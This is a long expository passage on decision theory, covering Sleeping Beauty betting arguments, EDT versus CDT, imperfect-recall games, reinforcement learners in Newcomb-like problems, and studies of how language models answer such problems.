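Briggs found a pair of bets that does defeat some thirders. Scaled to match Hitchcock's, the Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and each waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Accepting everything again costs $2 either way, since 17 − 19 = −2 and −14 + 6 + 6 = −2. Each kind of Beauty puts these values on a waking bet:

| Beauty | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
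|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | +$1.00 | −$6.50 |
| Thirder, CDT | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
| Halfer, EDT | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |
| Thirder, EDT | −$8.33 | +$1.67 |

The two in the middle refuse both bets. Their valuations always have the same sign, because an EDT halfer multiplies a bet's payoff by the number of times she will make it, while a CDT thirder multiplies the probability by the same number. Let W be a possible course of events, P(W) the halfer's probability for it, N(W) the number of wakings it contains, and X(W) what one bet pays. Both agents accept exactly when

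Σ P(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0

Briggs proves that nobody can inflict a sure loss on an agent who bets this way, and concludes that causalists should be thirders and evidentialists should be halfers. The proof assumes that Beauty makes the same choice at all wakings she can't tell apart, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin.

An EDT thirder counts the number of wakings twice, once in her beliefs and once in her payoffs, while a CDT halfer doesn't count it in either.

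More recent work further supports CDT thirders. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, shows that in "additive" games a CDT thirder always gets the highest expected payout as judged in advance, while a CDT halfer sometimes doesn't. But he warns against settling questions of belief by betting, since an agent can act strangely for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that Beauty shouldn't be maximising the expected value of her bets. He finds that if she instead follows a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, she avoids sure losses as a thirder but not as a halfer.

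### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof also assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015) drops this assumption in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* and shows that EDT then leads to a sure loss, whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder.

Beauty now always wakes on both days, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. A first coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines Tuesday's room. If it lands "grey", the room is grey, and if it lands "opposite", the room is black after a white Monday and white after a black one. On Sunday she can accept a bet that wins $22 on grey and loses $20 on opposite. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can accept another bet that loses $24 on grey and wins $9 on opposite. No one offers her a bet in a grey room.

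| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | White | White | Black | Black |
| Tuesday's room | Grey | Black | White | Grey |
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Room bets | −$24 | +$9 + $9 | +$9 + $9 | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1 on average, so CDT and EDT agents both accept it. Now suppose that Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out the last column and leaves three possibilities, each of which contains exactly one white room. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that each has a probability of 1/3, which makes "opposite" 2/3 likely. A CDT agent values the room bet at

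2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2

and refuses it. An EDT agent notices that nothing distinguishes white rooms from black ones except the colour, so if she accepts here, she almost certainly accepts in the black room too. If the coin says opposite, she will make the bet twice, and accepting is worth

2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in black rooms, so she loses $2 whatever the coins say.

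On Sunday she would have seen that this was a mistake, because accepting every room bet was then worth 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $24 = −$3. Conitzer attributes the change to her seeing the white room, which ruled out the only possibility in which accepting in a black room would lose money. She still counts the money she makes in black rooms after she has stopped counting what she might lose there.

A slip of coloured paper can have the same effect in the original problem. In *Technicolor Beauty*, by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, Beauty sees a red paper at one waking and a blue one at the other, in an order set by a separate random device. On the usual version of the halfer's rule, seeing red rules out one of the two possible heads cases, and her probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If she follows EDT and expects to bet alike whatever the colour, she now values Briggs's waking bet at +$1.67,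 as a thirder would, and takes it. Briggs counts this against the halfer's rule, because the colour of the paper is irrelevant to how the coin landed.

An evidentialist could escape Conitzer's bets by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she chooses in black rooms. Conitzer finds this implausible, because someone who sees Kim treat a person on her left kindly will expect her to be kind to people on her right. A brain scan might show that Beauty uses different parts of her brain in white and black rooms, but it might also show that colour makes no difference to how she decides, and one such case is enough for the argument.

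She could also change her beliefs by comparing herself, when in a white room, only with Beauties in white or black rooms, ignoring those in grey rooms. She would then think grey and opposite equally likely outcomes of the coin toss, value the room bet at −$3, and refuse it. But Conitzer sees no justification for ignoring the grey rooms except the bets themselves, and a belief about a coin shouldn't depend on which bets are offered in which rooms.

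The loss can also occur without amnesia. Conitzer replaces the forgetful Beauty with two psychological twins, White and Black, who share a bank account and can't communicate. White wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and Black wakes whenever she would have woken in a black one. Each treats her own choice as evidence of her twin's, and together they lose the same $2. Conitzer grants that a joint loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one agent, but notes that the twins want exactly the same thing.

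### A calculator that is right 99% of the time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised a simpler case of the same mistake. DiGiovanni (2024) quotes and responds to it in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. An agent thinks a mathematical statement X is 50% likely to be true. It consults a calculator that gives the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, and the calculator's output is that X is true. At what odds should the agent bet on X?

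Ordinarily it should risk up to $99 to win $1. But suppose that the universe is so large that it contains N copies of the agent, all facing this choice, and that the agent cares about the total amount of money they make. It expects every copy with the same reading to bet as it does. If X is true, 0.99N copies have read "true". If X is false, only 0.01N have. The agent first updates on its own reading, which raises the probability of X to 99%. It then works out what a bet that wins $1 or loses $L is worth to all the copies that make it:

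0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $L

This is positive as long as L is below

(0.99 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,801

The agent therefore bets at odds of up to 9,801 to 1, as though it were 99.99% certain. It counts the reading twice, first as evidence that X is true and again through the number of copies who share the winnings.

If a bookmaker offers a chance to win $1 at the risk of $1,000, the agent expects the copies to gain $0.88N in total. Before any of them looked at a calculator, it would have expected the same policy to lose

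0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 − 0.5 × 0.99N × $1 = $4.505N

The loss becomes certain if each copy also accepts a bet before reading its calculator. This bet loses $5 if X is true and wins $5.10 if X is false, so the copies consider it slightly favourable. Those who read "true" then risk their $1,000. If X is true, the copies together lose $5N on the first bet and win back $0.99N on the second. If X is false, they win $5.10N and lose $10N.

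Christiano's answer is that an EDT agent shouldn't update before it calculates. It should leave X at 50% and let the evidence enter only through the number of copies that see each reading. The bet is then worth

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $L

which is positive when L is below 99, as it should be. On this view, there is no reason to have updated beliefs apart from their use in setting odds, and an EDT agent's odds come out right without them.

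In this example, the agent can get the same result by discarding only those possibilities in which nobody sees what it sees. Some copy reads "true" whether or not X is true, so the agent discards nothing and X stays at 50%. This milder rule doesn't help with the coloured rooms, because waking in a white room rules out the last column of the table and the agent accepts the bet again. To refuse, it has to keep counting a possibility that it knows is false, like the agent that pays Nesov's predictor after losing the toss. An EDT agent that never updates avoids both losses, but it then depends on its prior, with the dangers that Demski's lizards illustrate.

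The calculator case also depends on which copies the agent takes into account. Suppose copies who read "false" can bet against X on the same terms, and the agent expects them to do so if it bets on X. Whether or not X is true, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $L, so the agent won't accept odds beyond 99 to 1 even if it has updated. It avoids the mistake here by treating its choice as evidence about copies with different information, although the same reasoning led to Beauty's loss in the coloured rooms.

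### Keeping both EDT and updating

DiGiovanni would rather keep both EDT and ordinary updating and accept the odd bets they lead to. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she sees that accepting both of Briggs's bets guarantees a loss and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, she later faces a single bet that is favourable given her beliefs at that point, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it merely because of a bet she made earlier. He compares accepting it to refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging when one had no chance to commit.

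So the agent can avoid the loss only if she can commit in advance, and a seller can charge her for the commitment. On Sunday, an EDT thirder expects to lose 0.5 × $19 − 0.5 × $12 = $3.50 on average from Briggs's waking bets, so she would pay up to that amount to bind herself. In Conitzer's case she would pay up to $3.

DiGiovanni also argues that beliefs shouldn't depend on how well they work with a decision theory. The bets are a problem only for someone who combines updating with EDT. If that were a reason not to update, someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is right would have to adjust how strongly she updates to fit the weight she gives each theory, which he calls "bizarrely ad hoc". How she updates would also depend on her values, because an agent that cares only about its own money has no reason to count its copies' winnings and will bet on the calculator at the usual odds. This is a strong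 objection to treating Briggs's pairing as an account of what to believe. It seems weaker against Christiano, who can let the agent believe anything about X as long as it doesn't use that belief to choose.

He also points out that agents who update less can still lose money. The proof that EDT works with the milder rule, which he credits to Oesterheld and Conitzer, requires that agents act alike exactly when they have the same information, and that each values the others' payoffs as much as its own. Conitzer's Beauty doesn't meet the first condition, because she acts the same way in rooms she can tell apart.

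Finally, DiGiovanni thinks there are reasons to update that don't depend on betting. An agent can ask how likely it was to exist. If a world with more observers gave it a better chance of existing, its existence is evidence for such a world, which leads to the thirder's rule. If it was certain to exist in any world with suitable conditions, it gets a different rule. He admits that the question is strange, and that his defence won't convince someone who simply thinks choices should be best from the earlier point of view.

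### A new case for one half

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) defends the halfer's answer and uses the betting arguments against thirders. Zhang, a physicist, wants to protect the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every outcome of a quantum coin toss occurs in some world. Critics have worried that this interpretation gives 1/2 for a quantum version of the problem when the right answer for an ordinary coin is 1/3. Zhang argues that the answer is 1/2 for both.

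On this account, counting wakings confuses how much an outcome contributes to a total with how likely it is. If a game pays $1 when a fair coin lands heads and $2 when it lands tails, a third of the money comes from heads on average, but the probability of heads is still 1/2. Zhang also thinks Elga's argument relies on information that Beauty lacks in the original problem. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty can infer from "it is Monday" that the toss hasn't happened, but she can't infer this if they tossed it on Sunday. Zhang holds that in the original problem she should raise her probability of heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, as the halfer David Lewis thought.

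This last step exposes Beauty to another sure loss, which the philosophers Kai Draper and Joel Pust described in 2008. Suppose that on Sunday she accepts a bet that loses $8 on heads and wins $9 on tails. On Monday the bookmaker tells her what day it is and offers her a second bet, which wins $6 on heads and loses $11 on tails. She values it at 2/3 × $6 − 1/3 × $11 = $0.33 and accepts, so she loses $2 in total either way. Because she makes the second bet only once, she accepts it whether she follows CDT or EDT. "Double halfers", who stay at 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, refuse the second bet, but Zhang rejects their view.

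In response to Hitchcock's bets, Zhang argues that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty. One reason is that her other choice may still lie in the future, whereas causalists usually treat as fixed what has already happened. Another is that a CDT agent who knew about the bets could refuse to take part in the experiment. That would save her money only by keeping her from a bet she would otherwise accept, just as the buyer in the Adversarial Offer paid to stay away from the boxes. Zhang also imagines waking Beauty 100 times after tails. A CDT halfer who accepted every bet would then lose $884 on tails, while an EDT halfer would refuse. But a CDT thirder would also refuse, because she would think heads had only a 1 in 101 chance. Zhang concludes that Beauty should follow EDT and therefore be a halfer, but Conitzer's coloured rooms show that an EDT halfer can be exploited too.

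### Games with a forgetful player

Game theorists study such problems as games of *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets something she once knew. Oesterheld and Conitzer have examined how the answers to Sleeping Beauty pair with decision theories in such games, and *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds on that work. Its examples include a program that runs on many phones at once. The copies can't consult one another, so planning for them is like planning for a single agent that keeps forgetting what it has done.

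They compare the plan that is best in advance with equilibria, which are plans that an updateful agent would not want to leave once the game had begun. They define an equilibrium in two ways. Under CDT with a thirder's beliefs, a plan is an equilibrium if the agent can't do better by acting differently now and keeping to the plan at every other point. Under EDT with a double halfer's beliefs, it is an equilibrium if she can't do better by adopting a different way of choosing at every point she can't tell apart from this one and keeping to the plan everywhere else.

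An invented game shows the difference between CDT and EDT agents. Beauty wakes twice, forgetting the first waking, and presses a left or a right button each time. She gets $10 if she presses left twice, $4 if she presses right twice, and nothing if her choices differ. Suppose she plans to press right. A CDT agent sees that pressing left only this time would lose the $4, so she keeps to the plan. An EDT agent expects to press the same button at the other waking, so she switches to left and gets $10. The best advance plan is to press left, and neither agent would depart from it. Tewolde and colleagues report that the best advance plan is always an equilibrium in both senses, so an updateful agent with matching beliefs has no reason to abandon it. The example shows that a CDT agent may also have no reason to abandon a worse plan.

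In this version of EDT, a choice is evidence only about points where the agent has the same information. Conitzer found this assumption implausible in the coloured rooms, and here it also loses the agent money. Suppose the first waking is in a white room and the second in a black one. An EDT agent who makes this assumption no longer expects that if she switches to left in one room, she will switch in the other, so she stays with right and gets $4. An EDT agent who treated her choice as evidence about both rooms would switch and get $10, but by the same reasoning she would lose $2 to Conitzer's bookmaker.

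Forgetful agents may also need to randomise. If Beauty gets $10 only when she presses different buttons at two identical wakings, any fixed choice earns nothing, while a coin toss at each waking earns $5 on average. Tewolde and colleagues note that an agent with perfect recall and no opponents never needs to randomise. A program that chooses recommendations on many phones does need to, because its designers would learn little about what users like if every copy recommended the same thing.

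Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best advance plan is NP-hard, which means that no one knows an efficient method that works in general. The same is true of finding an EDT equilibrium. A computer can find a CDT equilibrium by gradient descent, which improves a plan in small steps until no small change seems to help, but the result may be a plan like always pressing right. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to games with several forgetful players, where each player has to coordinate with her own other choices while responding to her opponents.

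## Machines that learn from their own earlier actions

Engineers seldom write a decision theory into an artificial agent. They train it through many small adjustments, and how they train it can lead it to act according to one theory or another. Casper conjectures that even a system more capable than any human could keep a weakness like those of the blackmail victim or the forgetful bettor. Such a system would make plainly bad choices in rare, contrived situations but do no worse in ordinary ones, so ordinary experience would give it little reason to change.

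Casper says the conjecture would be false if people could rarely or never build systems that had such flaws and at least human ability. That makes it hard to refute, because even if a handful of capable systems passed every test, someone might still build another that failed.

### Credit for a choice

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. Many methods estimate the value of a situation s at time t as

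V(s) = E[r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …]

where r(t) is the reward at time t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The sum starts at the present and leaves out anything the policy earned earlier or would have earned on another branch. Casper argues that a learner acting on such estimates becomes updateful. If it ever finds both transparent boxes full, it will learn that taking both pays $1,000 more.

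He suggests that crediting each act with the reward from the whole episode, including rewards that came before the act, would make the learner updateless. But with transparent boxes, all the money comes after the choice, so counting the whole episode gives the same total as counting only later rewards. Even when there are earlier rewards, counting them may not help. By evening the farmer has already received her $100 of help, so counting it raises the scores for paying and for keeping the money by the same amount.

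The learner also needs credit for its policy's effect on the prediction. Suppose it leaves the $1,000 behind with probability p when it sees that box B is full, and otherwise takes both boxes. The predictor samples one choice from this policy and fills the box accordingly, with a 1% chance of error. Box B is then full with probability f = 0.01 + 0.98p, and the learner's average reward is

f × ($1,001,000 − $1,000p) + (1 − f) × $1,000

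As p rises, this average changes at the rate

0.98 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000p) − $1,000f

The first term comes from finding box B full more often, and the second from giving up the $1,000. A method that compares acts only after the boxes are in view includes only the second term, so it pushes p towards zero, where the learner averages $11,000. With both terms, the rate is always above $978,000, so p rises to 1 and the average rises to $990,010.

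The training method could capture the first term by recording the predictor's sample as one of the learner's own acts and crediting it with the money that followed. It would then not need to count earlier rewards, since all the money comes after the sample. Another method could run each of several whole policies for many episodes and keep the one that earned the most.

Casper also argues that learning only from what actually happened pushes a learner towards EDT, while learning from what other acts would have earned pushes it towards CDT. With closed boxes, someone who compares winnings across rounds finds that one-boxers do better. Someone who is also told what the other choice would have paid sees every time that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Oesterheld (2019) found that when an agent seeks a high score from an overseer, its behaviour may match either its own decision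 theory or the overseer's, depending on the situation.

### Where learning ends up

Actual winnings don't always teach a learner to one-box. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners in situations where rewards depend on the policy as well as the act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the learner one-boxes but not what it will do this time. If it one-boxes with probability p, the payoffs average

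One box: 10p

Two boxes: 10p + 5

Two-boxing always looks better by 5, but the learner's overall average is 5 + 5p, where p is the fraction of the time it one-boxes, so it does best by always one-boxing. A learner that starts by one-boxing 90% of the time averages 9.5. Because two-boxing seems to give better results, it two-boxes more often. By the time it one-boxes only 10% of the time, its average has fallen to 5.5.

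Bell and colleagues proved that this limitation is general. Their result covers learners that estimate the value of each act, keep exploring, and in the long run pick the acts with the highest estimates. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, which means that each act it uses must be at least as good as any other, given that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stopped exploring could get stuck on one-boxing, because it would never find out that two boxes paid more.

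The result depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell and colleagues note that if she forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise in a way she fails to foresee, the problem becomes an ordinary one. Value-based learners can then find the best policy, which is to one-box if she is accurate enough. This may explain why standard learners in an early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), came to choose the acts with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Casper's link between actual winnings and EDT seems right when the predictor forecasts acts, but not when she forecasts policies.

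Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of learner takes the act that currently looks best and tries others only occasionally, so it can't settle on an even mix. Bell and colleagues built a problem with three acts in which a learner that can mix evenly still drifts away from an even mix whenever it gets close to one. They proved that in some problems even the long-run share of each act keeps changing. But some value-based learners do find the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows how they play.

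### Choosing by the worst case

An agent that compares whole policies can avoid these failures if it knows how the predictor works. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one built using *infra-Bayesianism*. Such an agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It values each policy by its result under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy.

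In their Newcomb test, the visible box holds $1 and the other holds $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, it can expect

$10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + $1 × (1 − p)

This rises with p when α is above 0.55, so one-boxing is better for any predictor more accurate than that. On average over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that a program can carry out the right calculation, but not that it can discover from experience that a predictor is at work.

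Infra-Bayesian agents also treat observations in an unusual way. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the value its policy would have had there to a running total. If (λμ, b) stands for a probability distribution μ with weight λ and running total b, the first step of the update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and g is a history's total reward. The agent then rescales the result. The aim is for it to judge a plan the same way before and after an observation. The Newcomb test doesn't show whether this would help with transparent boxes, because the agent sees nothing before it chooses.

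Another of their experiments tested what the caution costs. One of two slot machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better machine occasionally costs the player 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared agents by *regret*, how far they fell short of the best policy for the world they were in:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
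| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents here always took the act with the highest expected value. Planning for the worst case instead protects an agent against a badly wrong prior, which Demski's lizards also exploit. But worst-case planning yields about 39 less when the world is mostly safe and the prior was right.

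### When a machine's own act misleads it

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer learns something from his purchase, because the seller predicted it. A machine can make a similar inference when it isn't justified. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in *sequence models*, programs that estimate what comes next in a series from what came before. Language models are the best-known kind. An engineer can train such a model on records of an expert at work, then have it act by sampling what the expert would probably do next.

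In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the right one. Someone trains a model on the expert's record, which doesn't include how the expert knew. Asked to choose, the model picks each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1. In the record, everyone who opened box 1 found the prize there, so

P(prize in box 1 | chose box 1) = 1

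and the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same after picking box 2. The right answer is still 1/2, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, had nothing to do with where the prize was.

Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's own acts as interventions and everything else as ordinary evidence. If θ is the hidden fact, a is the model's act and o is what it then observes, the two ways of updating are

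Own act as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Own act as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), which describes how the expert would have chosen. The model can still learn from the effects of its action, but not from having chosen it.

A test with five slot machines shows how much this matters. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. If it happens to play machine 3, its probability that machine 3 is the best becomes:

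| Result | Own act as evidence | Own act as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 3 pays | 82% | 43% |
| Machine 3 doesn't pay | 33% | 8% |

A model that counts its own acts as evidence becomes more confident in machine 3 after playing it, even when the machine doesn't pay. In one run that Ortega and colleagues print, such a model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best and machine 3 paid only 5 times. In two of the three runs of this kind, the model ended up mostly playing the wrong machine. In the three runs that treated acts as interventions, the model tried more machines at first and came to favour the best one.

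The same thing could happen in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that says the restaurant is serving cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is serving tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. They attribute this to the model treating its own earlier sentences as if an informed person had written them. Adding a model's output to its later training data would reinforce the mistake. But the effect is small when the conversation reveals the relevant facts, and it disappears when the expert the model learned to imitate had no hidden information.

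Correcting the problem takes more than a new formula, because the model has to choose its own act during training and the expert then has to show what she would have done at that point. Recordings alone don't show how she would have continued after an act she never took. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open.

Their remedy is also wrong for an agent whose acts really are evidence. If the buyer who chose B2 ignored his own choice, he would still think the box was 70% likely to be full and would turn down 90 cents for something worth 75 cents on average. In Ahmed's Insurance, a smoker who ignores his act avoids the certain loss but ends up poorer on average. Whether an agent should learn from its own act depends on whether the act and the hidden fact share a source, such as a lesion or a prediction based on the agent's code.

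### EDT and CDT over many steps

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* sets out how agents of both kinds would handle a series of choices. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e what the agent then perceives and u(e) the utility of that. An agent with a policy π and a model μ of its surroundings values the act at

V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | …) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with π from there, and is zero once the agent reaches the end of its lifetime. The theories differ in what goes in place of the dots:

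- Action-evidential: μ(e | h, a)
- Policy-evidential: μ(e | h, a, π from the next step on)
- Causal: μ(e | h, do(a))

Past acts are part of the history h, so all three agents count them as evidence about hidden facts. The causal agent does not count the act it is now choosing, so its beliefs can jump as soon as it has acted. In Ortega and colleagues' model, the agent never counts its own acts as evidence, even after taking them.

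There are two evidential versions because an agent can also treat its future acts as evidence. In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and a doctor can remove it for a fee. A policy-evidential agent knows that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it pays for the treatment. There is only one causal version because intervening on a future act gives no information about the present.

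The policy-evidential agent conditions on h, so it isn't updateless, despite its name. All three agents are sophisticated choosers because they require each later act to be the best one at the time it is taken.

### How language models answer

We can't tell directly from a language model's training which decision theory it follows, so researchers have put questions to the models. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) published a set for this purpose in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced a larger set called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right.

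A model may correctly work out what CDT recommends and still advise against it. But apparent support for EDT could also partly reflect difficulty with causal reasoning, since models tested in a University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, scored 93.8% on questions about EDT but only 48.7% on questions about CDT. However, Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to favour EDT more, which suggests that lack of skill alone doesn't explain the preference.

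In an informal test, jacktlab found that all the major LLMs tested endorsed one-boxing in Newcomb's problem (*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*). Pilot results suggested that fewer models would cooperate with a copy of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the two problems have much the same structure. jacktlab also warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its answers.

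Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma instead of giving advice. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated at 100%, starting to cooperate every time somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, but never at 100%.

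Even for an EDT agent, the best choice depends on what the score means. Suppose that each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. If the score is the chance that the players choose alike, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 5/7, or about 71%. But many models calculated as if the other player would copy them with that probability and otherwise defect, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. The score at which a model starts to cooperate therefore doesn't by itself show how closely it follows EDT.

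*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that the model Kimi K2.6 became more sympathetic to CDT, even in abstract discussion, after reinforcement learning in Prisoner's Dilemmas against a twin. Bell and colleagues' result would lead one to expect this shift, though their proof covers much simpler learners. A commenter suggests instead that the model associates CDT with defecting and came to favour both.

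### Whether anyone has exploited such a system

None of these studies shows anyone exploiting a deployed system in the ways described earlier. The experiments with language models mostly record answers to hypothetical questions or choices in short games, and the reinforcement learning results come from small artificial problems.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used Dutch books to test language models, but only to check whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent. The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they revised their beliefs, but did much better when they could reason at length and run code. More consistent probabilities wouldn't protect an agent from the Adversarial Offer, because the buyer in that problem can have consistent probabilities each time he is asked.

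Kundu and colleagues' experiments suggest a more direct way to exploit a model. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so an opponent who could supply a false score might get such a model to cooperate while the opponent defected. With the payoffs above, the opponent would get $5 and the model nothing, but the model would have got $1 by defecting. The opponent would be exploiting the model's false belief about them, so the model could follow EDT correctly and still lose.

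Self-driving cars are the closest everyday example. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying cautious self-driving cars. A company might test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days and find that careful driving is better overall, because other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. Once drivers learn that the cars are always careful, they can cut in front and expect the cars to yield. The cars lose time, but they aren't necessarily choosing badly, because never yielding would help only if it deterred enough drivers to make up for the crashes with the rest.

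## What the cases share and where they differ

For most decisions, an agent loses nothing by updating on what it has seen. Let P(x | π) be the chance that an agent with policy π observes x, and let U(x, π) be its average payoff when it does. The whole policy is worth

V(π) = Σ P(x | π) · U(x, π)

Suppose that the chance of each observation is the same for every policy. Suppose also that the payoff after an observation depends only on what the agent does at that point, and not on what it would do elsewhere or how anyone predicts it will respond. If π(x) is the act that the policy prescribes after x, the sum becomes

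V(π) = Σ P(x) · U(x, π(x))

Changing the act after one observation now changes only one term. The agent can therefore find the best policy by picking the best act for each observation separately, which is how an updateful agent chooses.

The farmer's hay meets both conditions. Suppose that 60% of days are dry, and that cutting earns her $50 on a dry day and loses her $40 on a wet one. Cutting every day earns her an average of 0.6 × $50 − 0.4 × $40 = $14 a day, while cutting only on dry days earns her an average of $30. She finds the better policy by looking out of the window each morning, without comparing policies. Her neighbour's visit, unlike the weather, depends on what she would do in response.

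An agent facing several choices in a row can apply the same argument backwards from the last one, provided that what it sees next depends only on the history so far and its present act. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* calls a policy optimal and time consistent if, after every possible history, the act it prescribes has the highest value for an agent that follows the policy from then on. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can fail this test. Suppose a prize grows by $1 a day until the agent collects it, and the agent counts only what it will receive today and tomorrow. Every day it plans to collect the larger prize tomorrow, so it never collects the prize at all.

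The argument also assumes that the agent values a policy by valuing each branch separately and adding the results. Wakker says this separability makes updating simple under expected utility, and gives an example where it fails. A coin toss determines which of two choices a person faces. In each, she can take $40 or a 50% chance of $100. She gives extra weight to certainty, as people in experiments tend to. Before the toss, the plan of taking $40 in both cases scores 25.7, gambling in both scores 24.2, and doing one of each scores 23.9. Her best choice after heads therefore depends on what she would have chosen after tails, even though nobody is predicting her choices.

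Planning for the worst case can have the same effect. In an example from *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), the best advance plan is to guess that a hidden digit is 1 whatever the agent observes, which is wrong a third of the time. But after the observation, if the agent doesn't know how the observation bears on the digit, it will toss a coin and be wrong half the time, so it would pay beforehand to avoid observing.

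### Where the conditions fail

With transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects what it is likely to see. An agent that would leave the $1,000 sees a full box B 99% of the time, compared with 1% for an agent that would take it. The hitchhiker's arrival in town, the blackmailer's threat and the letter about termites also depend on the agent's policy. The letter reaches a payer with probability 1 − p and a refuser with probability p. An updateful agent treats the observation as given and ignores how its policy affected the chance of seeing it.

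In counterfactual mugging, the coin is equally likely to land tails whatever the agent's policy. The second condition fails because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Once the agent has seen tails, it drops the heads term from the sum, although its policy still affects that term. In the coloured rooms, Beauty's total winnings depend on what she does in both black and white rooms, and an EDT agent who sees a white room drops one of the terms that its policy affects.

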